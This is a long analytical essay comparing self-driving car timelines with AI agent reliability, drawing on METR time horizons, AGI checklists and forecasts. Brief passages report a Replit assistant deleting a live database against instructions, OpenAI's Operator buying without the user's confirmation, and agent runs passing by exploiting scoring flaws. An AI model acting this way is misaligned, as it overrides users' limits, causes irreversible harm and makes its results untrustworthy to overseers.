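Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, drew a more limited lesson from bets he lost. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023, and he made about a dozen similar bets because everyone disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60 percent. When the deadline came, he thought only Phoenix might qualify.

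In hindsight, he thought 30 to 40 percent would have been reasonable and 10 percent about as wrong as 60. He also doubted that the whole field had been wildly optimistic. The three people he had spoken to who worked on self-driving cars thought his even odds were crazy, though Waymo's own staff were much more hopeful a year later. In July 2023 he gave a new median estimate of about two and a half years for reaching ten large cities. Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026, very close to his date, but riders in four of them still needed an invitation.

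Christiano concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than academic benchmarks suggest, and he expects to see it throughout machine learning. But he called it "pretty ungrounded" to expect reliability to hold back software engineering as much as it holds back driving. A driver makes a long series of snap judgements and can't check them, while a software engineer can think carefully and run tests.

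### What delayed the cars

The demonstrations did come early, but the length of the delay depends on which one you count from. Waymo opened its service near Phoenix 34 years after a 1986 demonstration at Carnegie Mellon that Karpathy mentions, 13 years after DARPA's race, and about six years after Karpathy's own perfect ride. Someone applying the analogy to agents could therefore predict a delay of anywhere from about six to 34 years.

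Rare failures can explain only part of those years, because engineers also had to teach the cars ordinary driving. DARPA's robots didn't have to deal with pedestrians, and Google's cars still needed a driver in construction zones in 2012. Neither situation is rare. Rare failures better explain the period from 2017, when Waymo's cars were already demonstrating its 47 listed skills in traffic, to the public opening in 2020.

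Patel objected to the comparison with self-driving in the interview. Self-driving developers spent much of the decade building reliable perception and enough common sense to interpret, say, a person waving in the road, and current AI models already have a good deal of both. Putting an agent to work in a new field might then be like taking a finished driving system to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

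Karpathy wasn't sure how much the models can do without extra work, because they still have many gaps. Waymo's experience partly supports his doubt. The company told Axios that it had tried "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, and that on their own they couldn't meet its safety standard at its scale. However, Tesla uses an end-to-end system and also runs driverless taxis.

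### Whether agents fail in the same way

Narayanan and Kapoor have since helped measure the gap they described. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks five times, and also reworded the instructions and made some tools fail. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and almost none on the assistant tasks.

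One of their measures shows why accuracy isn't enough. If an agent solves a task in a fraction p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that solves each task in nine of ten runs scores 0.64. An agent that always solves nine of ten tasks and never solves the tenth has the same accuracy but scores 1, and its users can learn which task to do themselves. Even the newest models had only modest consistency.

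These are mostly common failures, so they resemble the problems of cars in early testing more than those of Waymo in 2020. We can't learn much about rare failures from the study. The newest models broke the customer service rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. But 26 tasks run five times each make only 130 runs, and by the 3/n rule, even if all of them were clean, that could not rule out a serious violation in one of every 43 runs. At that rate, a business that handled 10,000 requests a day would have more than 200 serious violations daily.

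Some serious failures have already happened in real use. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an AI assistant from the programming company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Agents therefore do seem to face rare, serious failures, though nobody yet knows how long the tail of such failures is.

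### What an error costs and who can fix it

The analogy is weakest where a person or a program can check an agent's work before it takes effect, because a passenger can't check a car's turn before the car makes it. Rabanser and colleagues think such checks explain why coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable. Suppose an agent fails at one task in ten, and tests catch nine out of ten of its bad results. Only one task in a hundred then ends with an undetected mistake, so the tests have raised reliability from 90% to 99% without any improvement in the agent.

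This depends on having a good way to check the results. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98 percent, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify.

Some errors are also impossible to undo. Programmers can reverse a bad edit with version control, which stores earlier versions of their code. As *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out, version control can restore a program but not a database or an external service. A company may have a backup of deleted data, but it can't take back passwords that an agent has leaked.

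Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions appeared irreversible, but this is less reassuring for long tasks. If such actions were equally likely at every step, a task of 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one. Most of them are presumably intentional, such as sending an email to a customer, so 55 percent is the chance that a task includes an action where a mistake could be permanent, not the chance of a mistake.

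Agents also do a lot of work quickly. Patel suggested that a person makes a driving mistake about once every seven years, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. Karpathy answered that a coding agent could very easily break an important system once every seven years. If a company ran 1,000 agents at human speed and each made one catastrophic error in seven years, the company would have a catastrophic error every two or three days.

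### Narrower jobs, lighter rules and cheaper copies

Waymo started in an easy part of the Phoenix suburbs, and a company can similarly restrict where an AI agent works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They can let the same model edit a test copy of a program freely, require approval before it changes the live version, and give it no access to customer data. Developers therefore have more control over an agent's surroundings than a taxi company has over the streets, where it can't remove the pedestrians.

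But Karpathy thinks general software engineering may be the harder problem, because driving is only one of thousands of things people do. An agent that handles one kind of refund could become independent long before one that takes any programming job, just as driverless taxis already operate within 50 square miles while Level 5, which means driving anywhere, still hasn't arrived.

Self-driving cars and AI agents differ more sharply in how they are regulated. The California DMV issues separate permits for testing and deploying driverless cars, while a company can let an agent edit the company's code without outside approval. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to remain slow in fields such as medicine, where regulators already control high-risk products. Elsewhere, companies may stop supervising their agents too early. The history of self-driving is a better guide to when agents will be reliable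 enough to work unsupervised than to when companies will let them.

AI agents are much easier to spread than self-driving cars. A robotaxi company has to buy a car for every extra copy of its driving software, whereas another copy of an agent needs only computing power. Karpathy granted this point to Patel, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything in the physical world.

Unlike a car, an agent can also take minutes over a decision, since a task such as programming usually doesn't change while the agent decides. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a test in which eight AI models navigated a simulated city. On the hardest routes, they completed 19.8 percent of trips safely when the simulation paused while they computed each decision, but only 0.7 percent when it kept running.

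### METR's comparison

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* put driving and agents on the same scale. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person takes. For most domains, METR estimated this from published test scores and how long people needed to answer the questions.

For Tesla, METR used the owners' tracker and counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. It left out software versions with few miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and assumed speeds of 30 and 60 miles per hour. It then multiplied the average time between disengagements by ln 2 to get the 50 percent time horizon. That month, Fortune (2025) reported that owners were going about 340 miles between critical disengagements. At METR's speeds, 340 miles take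 8.5 hours, and multiplying by ln 2 gives a time horizon of about six hours.

| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving | About 6 hours, if only critical disengagements count | About 20 months |

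Driving was therefore improving much more slowly than software, though its time horizon wasn't short. METR found no subject in which progress was slower than exponential.

METR called the individual results noisy. It had no human timings for many of the tests, so it had to estimate how long people would take. It expected tests to be easier than real work, partly because developers can train models on tasks that are easy to score. Only the Tesla data came from real use, and owners may switch the software on only where they expect it to handle the driving. A failed programming test may harm nobody, so it isn't equivalent to a critical disengagement.

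METR considered the lack of Waymo data a bigger problem than Tesla owners' choice of roads. Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but METR couldn't interpret Waymo's claims of thousands of miles between interventions. California's disengagement reports have gaps, but they show that Waymo's average distance between disengagements doubled about every 19 months from 2016 to 2020, before its launch. That pace is similar to Tesla's, so the slow growth was probably not unique to Tesla.

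The difference in pace matters because it determines how long a system takes to go from succeeding half the time to succeeding almost always. If the failure rate is constant, the 99.9 percent time horizon is 693 times shorter than the 50 percent one, so the horizon has to double about 9.4 times to close the gap. Under METR's usual curve, in which doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, the gap is 11.5 doublings. The table uses both assumptions.

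| Success rate wanted | Doublings needed | Wait at 20 months each | Wait at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 to 8 | 10 to 13 years | 2 to 3 years |
| 99.9% | 9 to 12 | 16 to 19 years | 3 to 4 years |
| 99.99% | 13 to 15 | 21 to 26 years | 4 to 5 years |

Agents would still become impressive before they became reliable, but the delay could be several times shorter than it was for cars. These figures come from extending the curves well beyond the data. METR says that measuring even a 99 percent time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length.

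### What has happened since

Tesla's figures have improved much faster since METR made its comparison. The owners averaged 1,950 miles between critical disengagements in June 2026, a distance that had doubled about every four and a half months since July 2025. Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* fits a longer trend with a doubling time of just under a year, which is still much shorter than METR's 20 months. METR's estimate for driving was therefore probably specific to its period.

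Progress in software has not slowed. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR's updated tests give a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. Some forecasters have been too cautious about software, whereas most executives were too optimistic about self-driving cars. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that software forecasts made a month earlier already seemed "much too conservative".

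General AI models are also getting better at controlling robots, which is closer to driving. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) reports that the best average score on six tasks doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That period covers only about two doublings, and the models rarely completed a whole task, partly because the test limited how many actions they could take.

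### Agents that help to build agents

A coding agent can help build its successor, whereas a car that drives well doesn't help engineers write better driving software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes about 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If agents doubled the speed of algorithmic progress and computing power grew as before, the time horizon would double about every 90 days instead of every 131. Nothing comparable happened in driving before 2020, so this feedback is a good reason to expect a shorter delay for agents.

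Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on AI lie outside the systems themselves, and would even if AI improved itself. The need to test for rare failures is one such limit, though it restricts agents less than it did cars. By the 3/n rule, a company needs about 30,000 tasks without a serious failure to show that an agent fails seriously on fewer than one task in 10,000. Many copies of an agent could finish those tasks in days, but someone has to check the results, and the tasks have to include the situations that will cause trouble in real use.

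## Capability checklists for general AI

Researchers have listed abilities for AI in general, much as DARPA and NHTSA did for driving. These lists usually target artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. AGI is not the same as full autonomy, because a system with every human ability might still need supervision, and a much narrower one might not. But a list of abilities is an obvious place to look for signs that agents will soon work alone, and several forecasts start from one.

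### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its checklist has ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each ability makes up 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

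| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip around fixed flights and a meeting | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2% | 4% |
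| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different totals. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the score still listed only these two models.

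GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the total rose by about one point a month. At that pace it would reach 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, so the same extrapolation would never give that category the ten points needed for a total of 100%.

### Two systems at 90 percent

Suppose System A scores 9 out of 10 on each of ten abilities, while System B scores 10 on nine of them and 0 on long-term memory storage. Both have an AGI score of 90%. A company asks each system to move its payroll to new software over four weeks. On the second day, a manager explains that night staff earn overtime under a different rule. System A will probably remember this in the third week. System B will have lost it by the next session, so somebody has to remind it of the rule and everything else it has learned, or check every payslip. Only System A has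 a chance of finishing the job unattended, even though System B scores higher on nine of the ten abilities.

Even A may not manage it. If its memory score of 9 meant that it retained nine facts in ten, it would have a 12% chance of retaining all of twenty such rules.

Hendrycks and colleagues are aware of this problem. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and warn that a system like B would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

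An alternative is to score a system by its weakest ability, which gives A 90% and B 0%. It seems more sensible to count only the abilities that a particular job requires, though somebody then has to know what those are. If every ability counted, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0%, even though GPT-5's total is double GPT-4's. Weaknesses that don't matter for the job would also lower the score. A deaf programmer, for example, could score very low on auditory processing and still work well alone.

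System B might also make up for its missing memory by keeping notes. Developers already do something similar by giving a model a very long text to read each time, a kind of workaround that Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". They argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of context. That is a reasonable objection to calling such a system generally intelligent, but it matters less for autonomy. If B writes the overtime rule in a file and reads it every morning, the night staff get the right pay, so a zero on the list doesn't prove that an agent needs supervision.

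A score of 100% wouldn't prove that a system is fully autonomous. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition of general AI used by Hendrycks and colleagues excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether performing when prompted is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

### Google DeepMind's frameworks

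In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris published Levels of AGI, a framework that grades systems by how well they perform compared with skilled adults and by how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "competent" system does at least as well as 50% of those adults, an "expert" one as well as 90% and a "virtuoso" one as well as 99%. According to *AGI Defined*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the team classed the large models of the time as "emerging AGI", one level below competent.

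The framework puts autonomy on a separate scale, from using AI as a tool to letting it act as an agent. This avoids a problem with SAE's driving levels, which often lead people to confuse a system's skill with its duties. A company can use an expert-level system as a tool or give a merely competent one too much freedom.

In March 2026, Burnell and Kelly's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a second Google DeepMind framework and a public contest to build tests for it. The accompanying paper, also titled *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), argues that researchers need better measurements to communicate progress well. Endigest lists the framework's ten abilities as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Researchers would give the same tests to an AI and to a representative sample of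 people, then see where the AI ranks among the people on each ability.

The AGI score has no separate component for metacognition, which includes judging what one does and doesn't know. Yet metacognition seems especially relevant to autonomy, because an agent that recognises when it can't handle a situation can stop and ask for help. Koopman warned that a car may fail to do this.

The comparison with people also gives a natural pass mark, since companies let ordinary employees work alone. But this assumes that an AI that scores like a person on tests also makes the same kinds of mistakes. An AI could match the average adult on all ten abilities and still, once in ten thousand tasks, do something no adult would do.

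### Hanson's twenty-year question

Neither of Google DeepMind's frameworks gives a date. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson, who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, tried to estimate one from the field's rate of progress. He asked people with long experience in AI how far their own part of the field had come in twenty years, as a share of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. Most answered 10% or less. Hanson kept adding answers until 2017, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) tabulates them.

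The extrapolation is simple. A field that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years needs 400 years for the whole of it, so it has 380 left. Applied to some of the individual answers, it gives these dates:

| Expert and year | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Implied date of human-level ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 2093 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 2192 |
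| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 2196 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 2392 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | After 3990 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | After 5990 |

Hanson concluded that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* took the median of the survey answers and got 372 years from 2020.

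The experts had no common unit for measuring progress. Cardie and Kautz both judged progress in language, three years apart, and the difference between their estimates of 20% and 10% moves the implied date by a century. The method also needs a rule for combining fields. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level, but an agent might need human-level ability in only a few of these fields, or might need it in the slowest one.

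The most serious weakness is the assumption of a constant pace. Four of the nine people who told Hanson about the trend in their field thought progress was speeding up. If a field's total progress doubles every four years, it goes from 5% to 100% in about 17 years, instead of 380 at a constant pace.

In a larger survey, the answer varied widely with respondents' experience. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question about progress since they had entered their field, and used 107 of the answers. The median extrapolation was only 36 years from 2020. It was 142 years among the eight people with at least 20 years in their field, and 24 years among those with less than ten. Newer researchers may have seen only the fastest period, or they may be easier to impress. Their answers would be the better guide if progress was accelerating, but nobody could be sure of that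 in 2016.

Experts also contradicted these extrapolations when asked directly for a date. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that surveys put human-level AI thirty or forty years away, even though most fields had apparently covered only 5 or 10% of the distance in twenty years. One possible explanation she gave was that Hanson's small sample happened to include slow fields or researchers who were hard to impress.

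Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing in 2025, 68 years before the date implied by Cardie's answer. This is only a partial check, because their tests are fairly simple and natural language processing may include harder problems, but those differences can't easily explain so large an error. The carmakers' executives heard "90 percent" and expected the rest to come quickly, while Hanson heard "5 percent" and expected the rest to take centuries. Both assumed that the remaining work would take time in proportion to its size, or less, which made the executives' forecasts too early and Hanson's too late.

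### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with the forecasting company FutureSearch on *Timelines Forecast*, the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. The forecast tried to estimate how long AI would take to gain each missing ability, to predict when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI agent that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has engineers, each working 30 times as fast, on 5% of its computing budget.

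They began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as making a piece of code run faster. They considered the benchmark saturated when an AI scored 1.5, which they thought was about what the best human could achieve in eight hours. The best model had scored roughly 0.6, and a curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. Fitting the curve required a maximum score, which nobody knew, so they assumed about 2.0. If they had assumed a maximum below 1.5, the curve would never have reached 1.5.

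Even short-term forecasts of benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters expected the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to rise from 72% to 88% during 2025, but it reached 81%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, they underestimated progress by a larger margin.

Lifland and Jurkovic then listed what a system that had saturated RE-Bench would still lack. Each milestone kept all the earlier requirements and added a new one. The forecasters estimated how many months each would take at the 2024 rate of progress:

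| Gap | What the system must newly do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
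| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run many more copies than there are engineers, much faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Whatever the list left out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum** | | **43** | **33** | **75** |

The sums are rough, because adding medians doesn't give the median of the total. The forecasters also expected AI to speed up its own development, which would shorten the calendar time. Their simulations gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

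The largest disagreement was about feedback loops. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Dan Schwarz explained FutureSearch's view that developers train models with quick signals, such as whether a test passes, but longer projects may not provide them. If a project takes a person six months, researchers may need about that long to produce training examples or check results, so it is hard to see how they could develop an AI for such projects in much less time.

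### Gaps that nobody listed

Critics doubted that the list was complete. *Comments on AI 2027* objected that there was no particular reason to choose these gaps, and that people tend to discover new ones once AI has closed the old ones. One missing item it named was the ability to come up with new ideas. Lifland replied that a superhuman coder didn't seem to need this much, and that AI could already do it to some extent. But Lifland conceded the broader point, since people had once thought that playing chess well would require general intelligence. *Comments on AI 2027* also argued that some work may be impossible to benchmark, including judgements that depend on context.

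The forecasters added the "other" row for difficulties they hadn't foreseen. This improves on the driving checklists, which had no such row, but it may have been too small, at about 9% of Jurkovic's sum, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Schwarz thought the most likely unforeseen difficulty was communication, because a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, who does what and how to combine the results. Three to six months looks short next to the three years Waymo needed after largely satisfying its own list, although software has been improving much faster than driving did.

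The milestones also set a fairly low standard of reliability. A system passes if it succeeds on 80% of month-long projects. Lifland chose this standard because the AI had to finish as quickly and cheaply as people do, and human programmers would often miss that target too. But the forecast doesn't cover what happens in the other 20%, which a company needs to know before it leaves agents alone with important projects.

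In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, mainly to account better for diminishing returns in research, and the median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. That December the authors reported a mistake in their code, which made AI's effect on the pace of research grow too quickly at first. In their example, a speed-up that starts at 1.1 times and ends at 8.5 should have been 1.87 times at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06. The bug had made the median about nine months too early. Lifland also found an error in the estimate for cost and speed, which should have been between 0.7 and 1.9 years instead of about seven months. These changes are small compared with the original uncertainty, since Lifland's 80% range ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050, but they show that a detailed model's forecast can shift by more than a year without any new evidence about AI.

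The *AI 2027* forecasters published a replacement model at the end of 2025 and have since reviewed the scenario's predictions. In early 2026 they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by the middle of the year at 70 to 90%. The early 2026 average combined widely varying results. Easily counted quantities had kept much closer to the forecast than the boost that AI gave to AI research, which mattered most for the forecast. The leading companies' revenue was at about 80% of the prediction, while the research boost was at only about 17%, though the forecasters consider the boost hard to measure.

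### How fast one item can fall

Some items on these lists change very quickly. The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks in ARC-AGI-1, and by 2024 the best entry had reached 53.5%. The second version was much harder. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% in May 2025, too low to distinguish from noise.

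*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, replaced the puzzles with small games. Each has at least six levels on a 64-by-64 grid. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to explore, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so trying everything at random gives a very low score. People could solve all of the games, but frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026.

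In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The March scores were all close to zero, so they showed no trend from which to predict this result.

A change like this may have little effect on a checklist's total score. Hendrycks and colleagues count ARC-AGI's puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points. Mastering such puzzles completely could therefore add at most three points to GPT-5's AGI score.

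It is less clear how far the new ability extends beyond the test. The foundation believes developers' training had covered the first two versions, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model matched the numbers in the grids to the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or give the colour code. The foundation designed the third version to be harder to prepare for, with private games that differ from the public ones.

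For someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, GPT-6.2 Astra's score is some evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar task without instructions. GPT-5 had scored zero on a related ability, adapting to unstated rules. But the score is poor evidence about rare or serious mistakes, because the games are turn-based, some include an undo button, and losing one harms nobody.

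## Controlled tests of AI agents

Controlled tests come closer than capability checklists to showing whether an agent can finish a job. Researchers give an agent a whole task, let it work without help and score the result. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind, and forecasters now extrapolate it much as they could once have extrapolated Waymo's miles per disengagement.

### How METR measures a time horizon

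METR begins by timing people. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that a single very slow attempt doesn't distort much. For example, picking out which of four files is a shell script takes about three seconds, while rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

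Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study and six times each in later ones. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Reviewers also look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

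p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h and β are numbers chosen to fit the data. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%.

METR's figures for GPT-5, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that β is about 0.81, from which we can calculate the rest of the curve:

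| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

### The newest results

The original study found that the 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. Growth has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

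The one-week figure is less certain than the GPT-5 figure because METR has timed few people on tasks that long. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The uncertainty was already large for shorter horizons. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes, the figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), but the upper end of the range was about 21 hours, or 4.4 times the estimate. A larger set of tasks reduced that ratio to 2.3.

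The growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis included people who had tried a task and failed. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace. By comparison, forecasts from Waymo's disengagements moved by decades depending on which years the forecaster used.

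The trend could still be affected if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

How hard it is to extend a model's time horizon also depends on where it starts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This may have exaggerated progress while models were crossing that range, but the best models passed it in 2025, and above it Fithian's curve is close to METR's assumption.

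### Why a week-long horizon doesn't mean a week unchecked

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a time horizon as a measure of how hard a task is. It rejects the common reading of the horizon as the length of time an agent can work alone, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The more important problem is that an agent fails half the tasks at its 50% horizon. In the original study, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long. If GPT-6 Astra's curve has the same shape as GPT-5's, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to about 7 hours at 80%, 9 minutes at 99% and 30 seconds at 99.9%. The last two figures come from extending the curve far beyond the data and could be badly wrong. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks would ruin the measurement. If 1% of the tasks were impossible because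 of mistakes in their instructions, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%.

Still, they show how much the answer depends on the reliability a user needs. A programmer who reads every change before accepting it may be satisfied with a 50% success rate, but a company that wants no human review needs a much higher rate and can safely hand over only much shorter tasks.

The score also doesn't reflect how an agent fails. An agent that stops and reports that it is stuck gets the same mark as one that deletes the user's files. In the original study, METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model. GPT-4's most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed, which accounted for 12 of its failures and only 2 of o1's. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. This change is an improvement for a supervisor if the agent admits that it has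 given up.

The task lengths can also mislead, because METR's testers had never seen the code before and so resemble new contractors more than experienced employees. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A 40-hour task could therefore take someone who knows the project about two to eight hours. A manager who hears that an agent can do "a week's work" will probably overestimate how much it can do.

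Real work is also messier than METR's tests. In its original study, METR rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, and METR found no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. This is fairly good evidence that messiness delays agents rather than stopping them, though even the messier tasks were scored automatically. In a later study, METR had people judge the overall quality of agents' work, and performance dropped substantially.

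Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to directly measure the gap between how AI agents perform on tests and at work. He estimated that the best models of September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes he derived from OpenAI's internal data. The 26.7-hour estimate seems too high, since it comes from a general index of AI capability, and METR's own result for GPT-6 Astra suggests about 7 hours. Using 7 hours, the gap would still be about 35-fold. Part of that gap may exist because researchers give agents jobs that nobody could finish, whereas people had completed most of METR's tasks.

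### Repeating the same task

Very different kinds of agent can have the same success rate. Under the constant failure rate that Ord proposed, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes.

In METR's repeated runs of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a constant chance of failing per minute, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results, since they are similar in length. This suggests that much of what looks like unreliability is a difference between tasks the model can do and tasks it can't.

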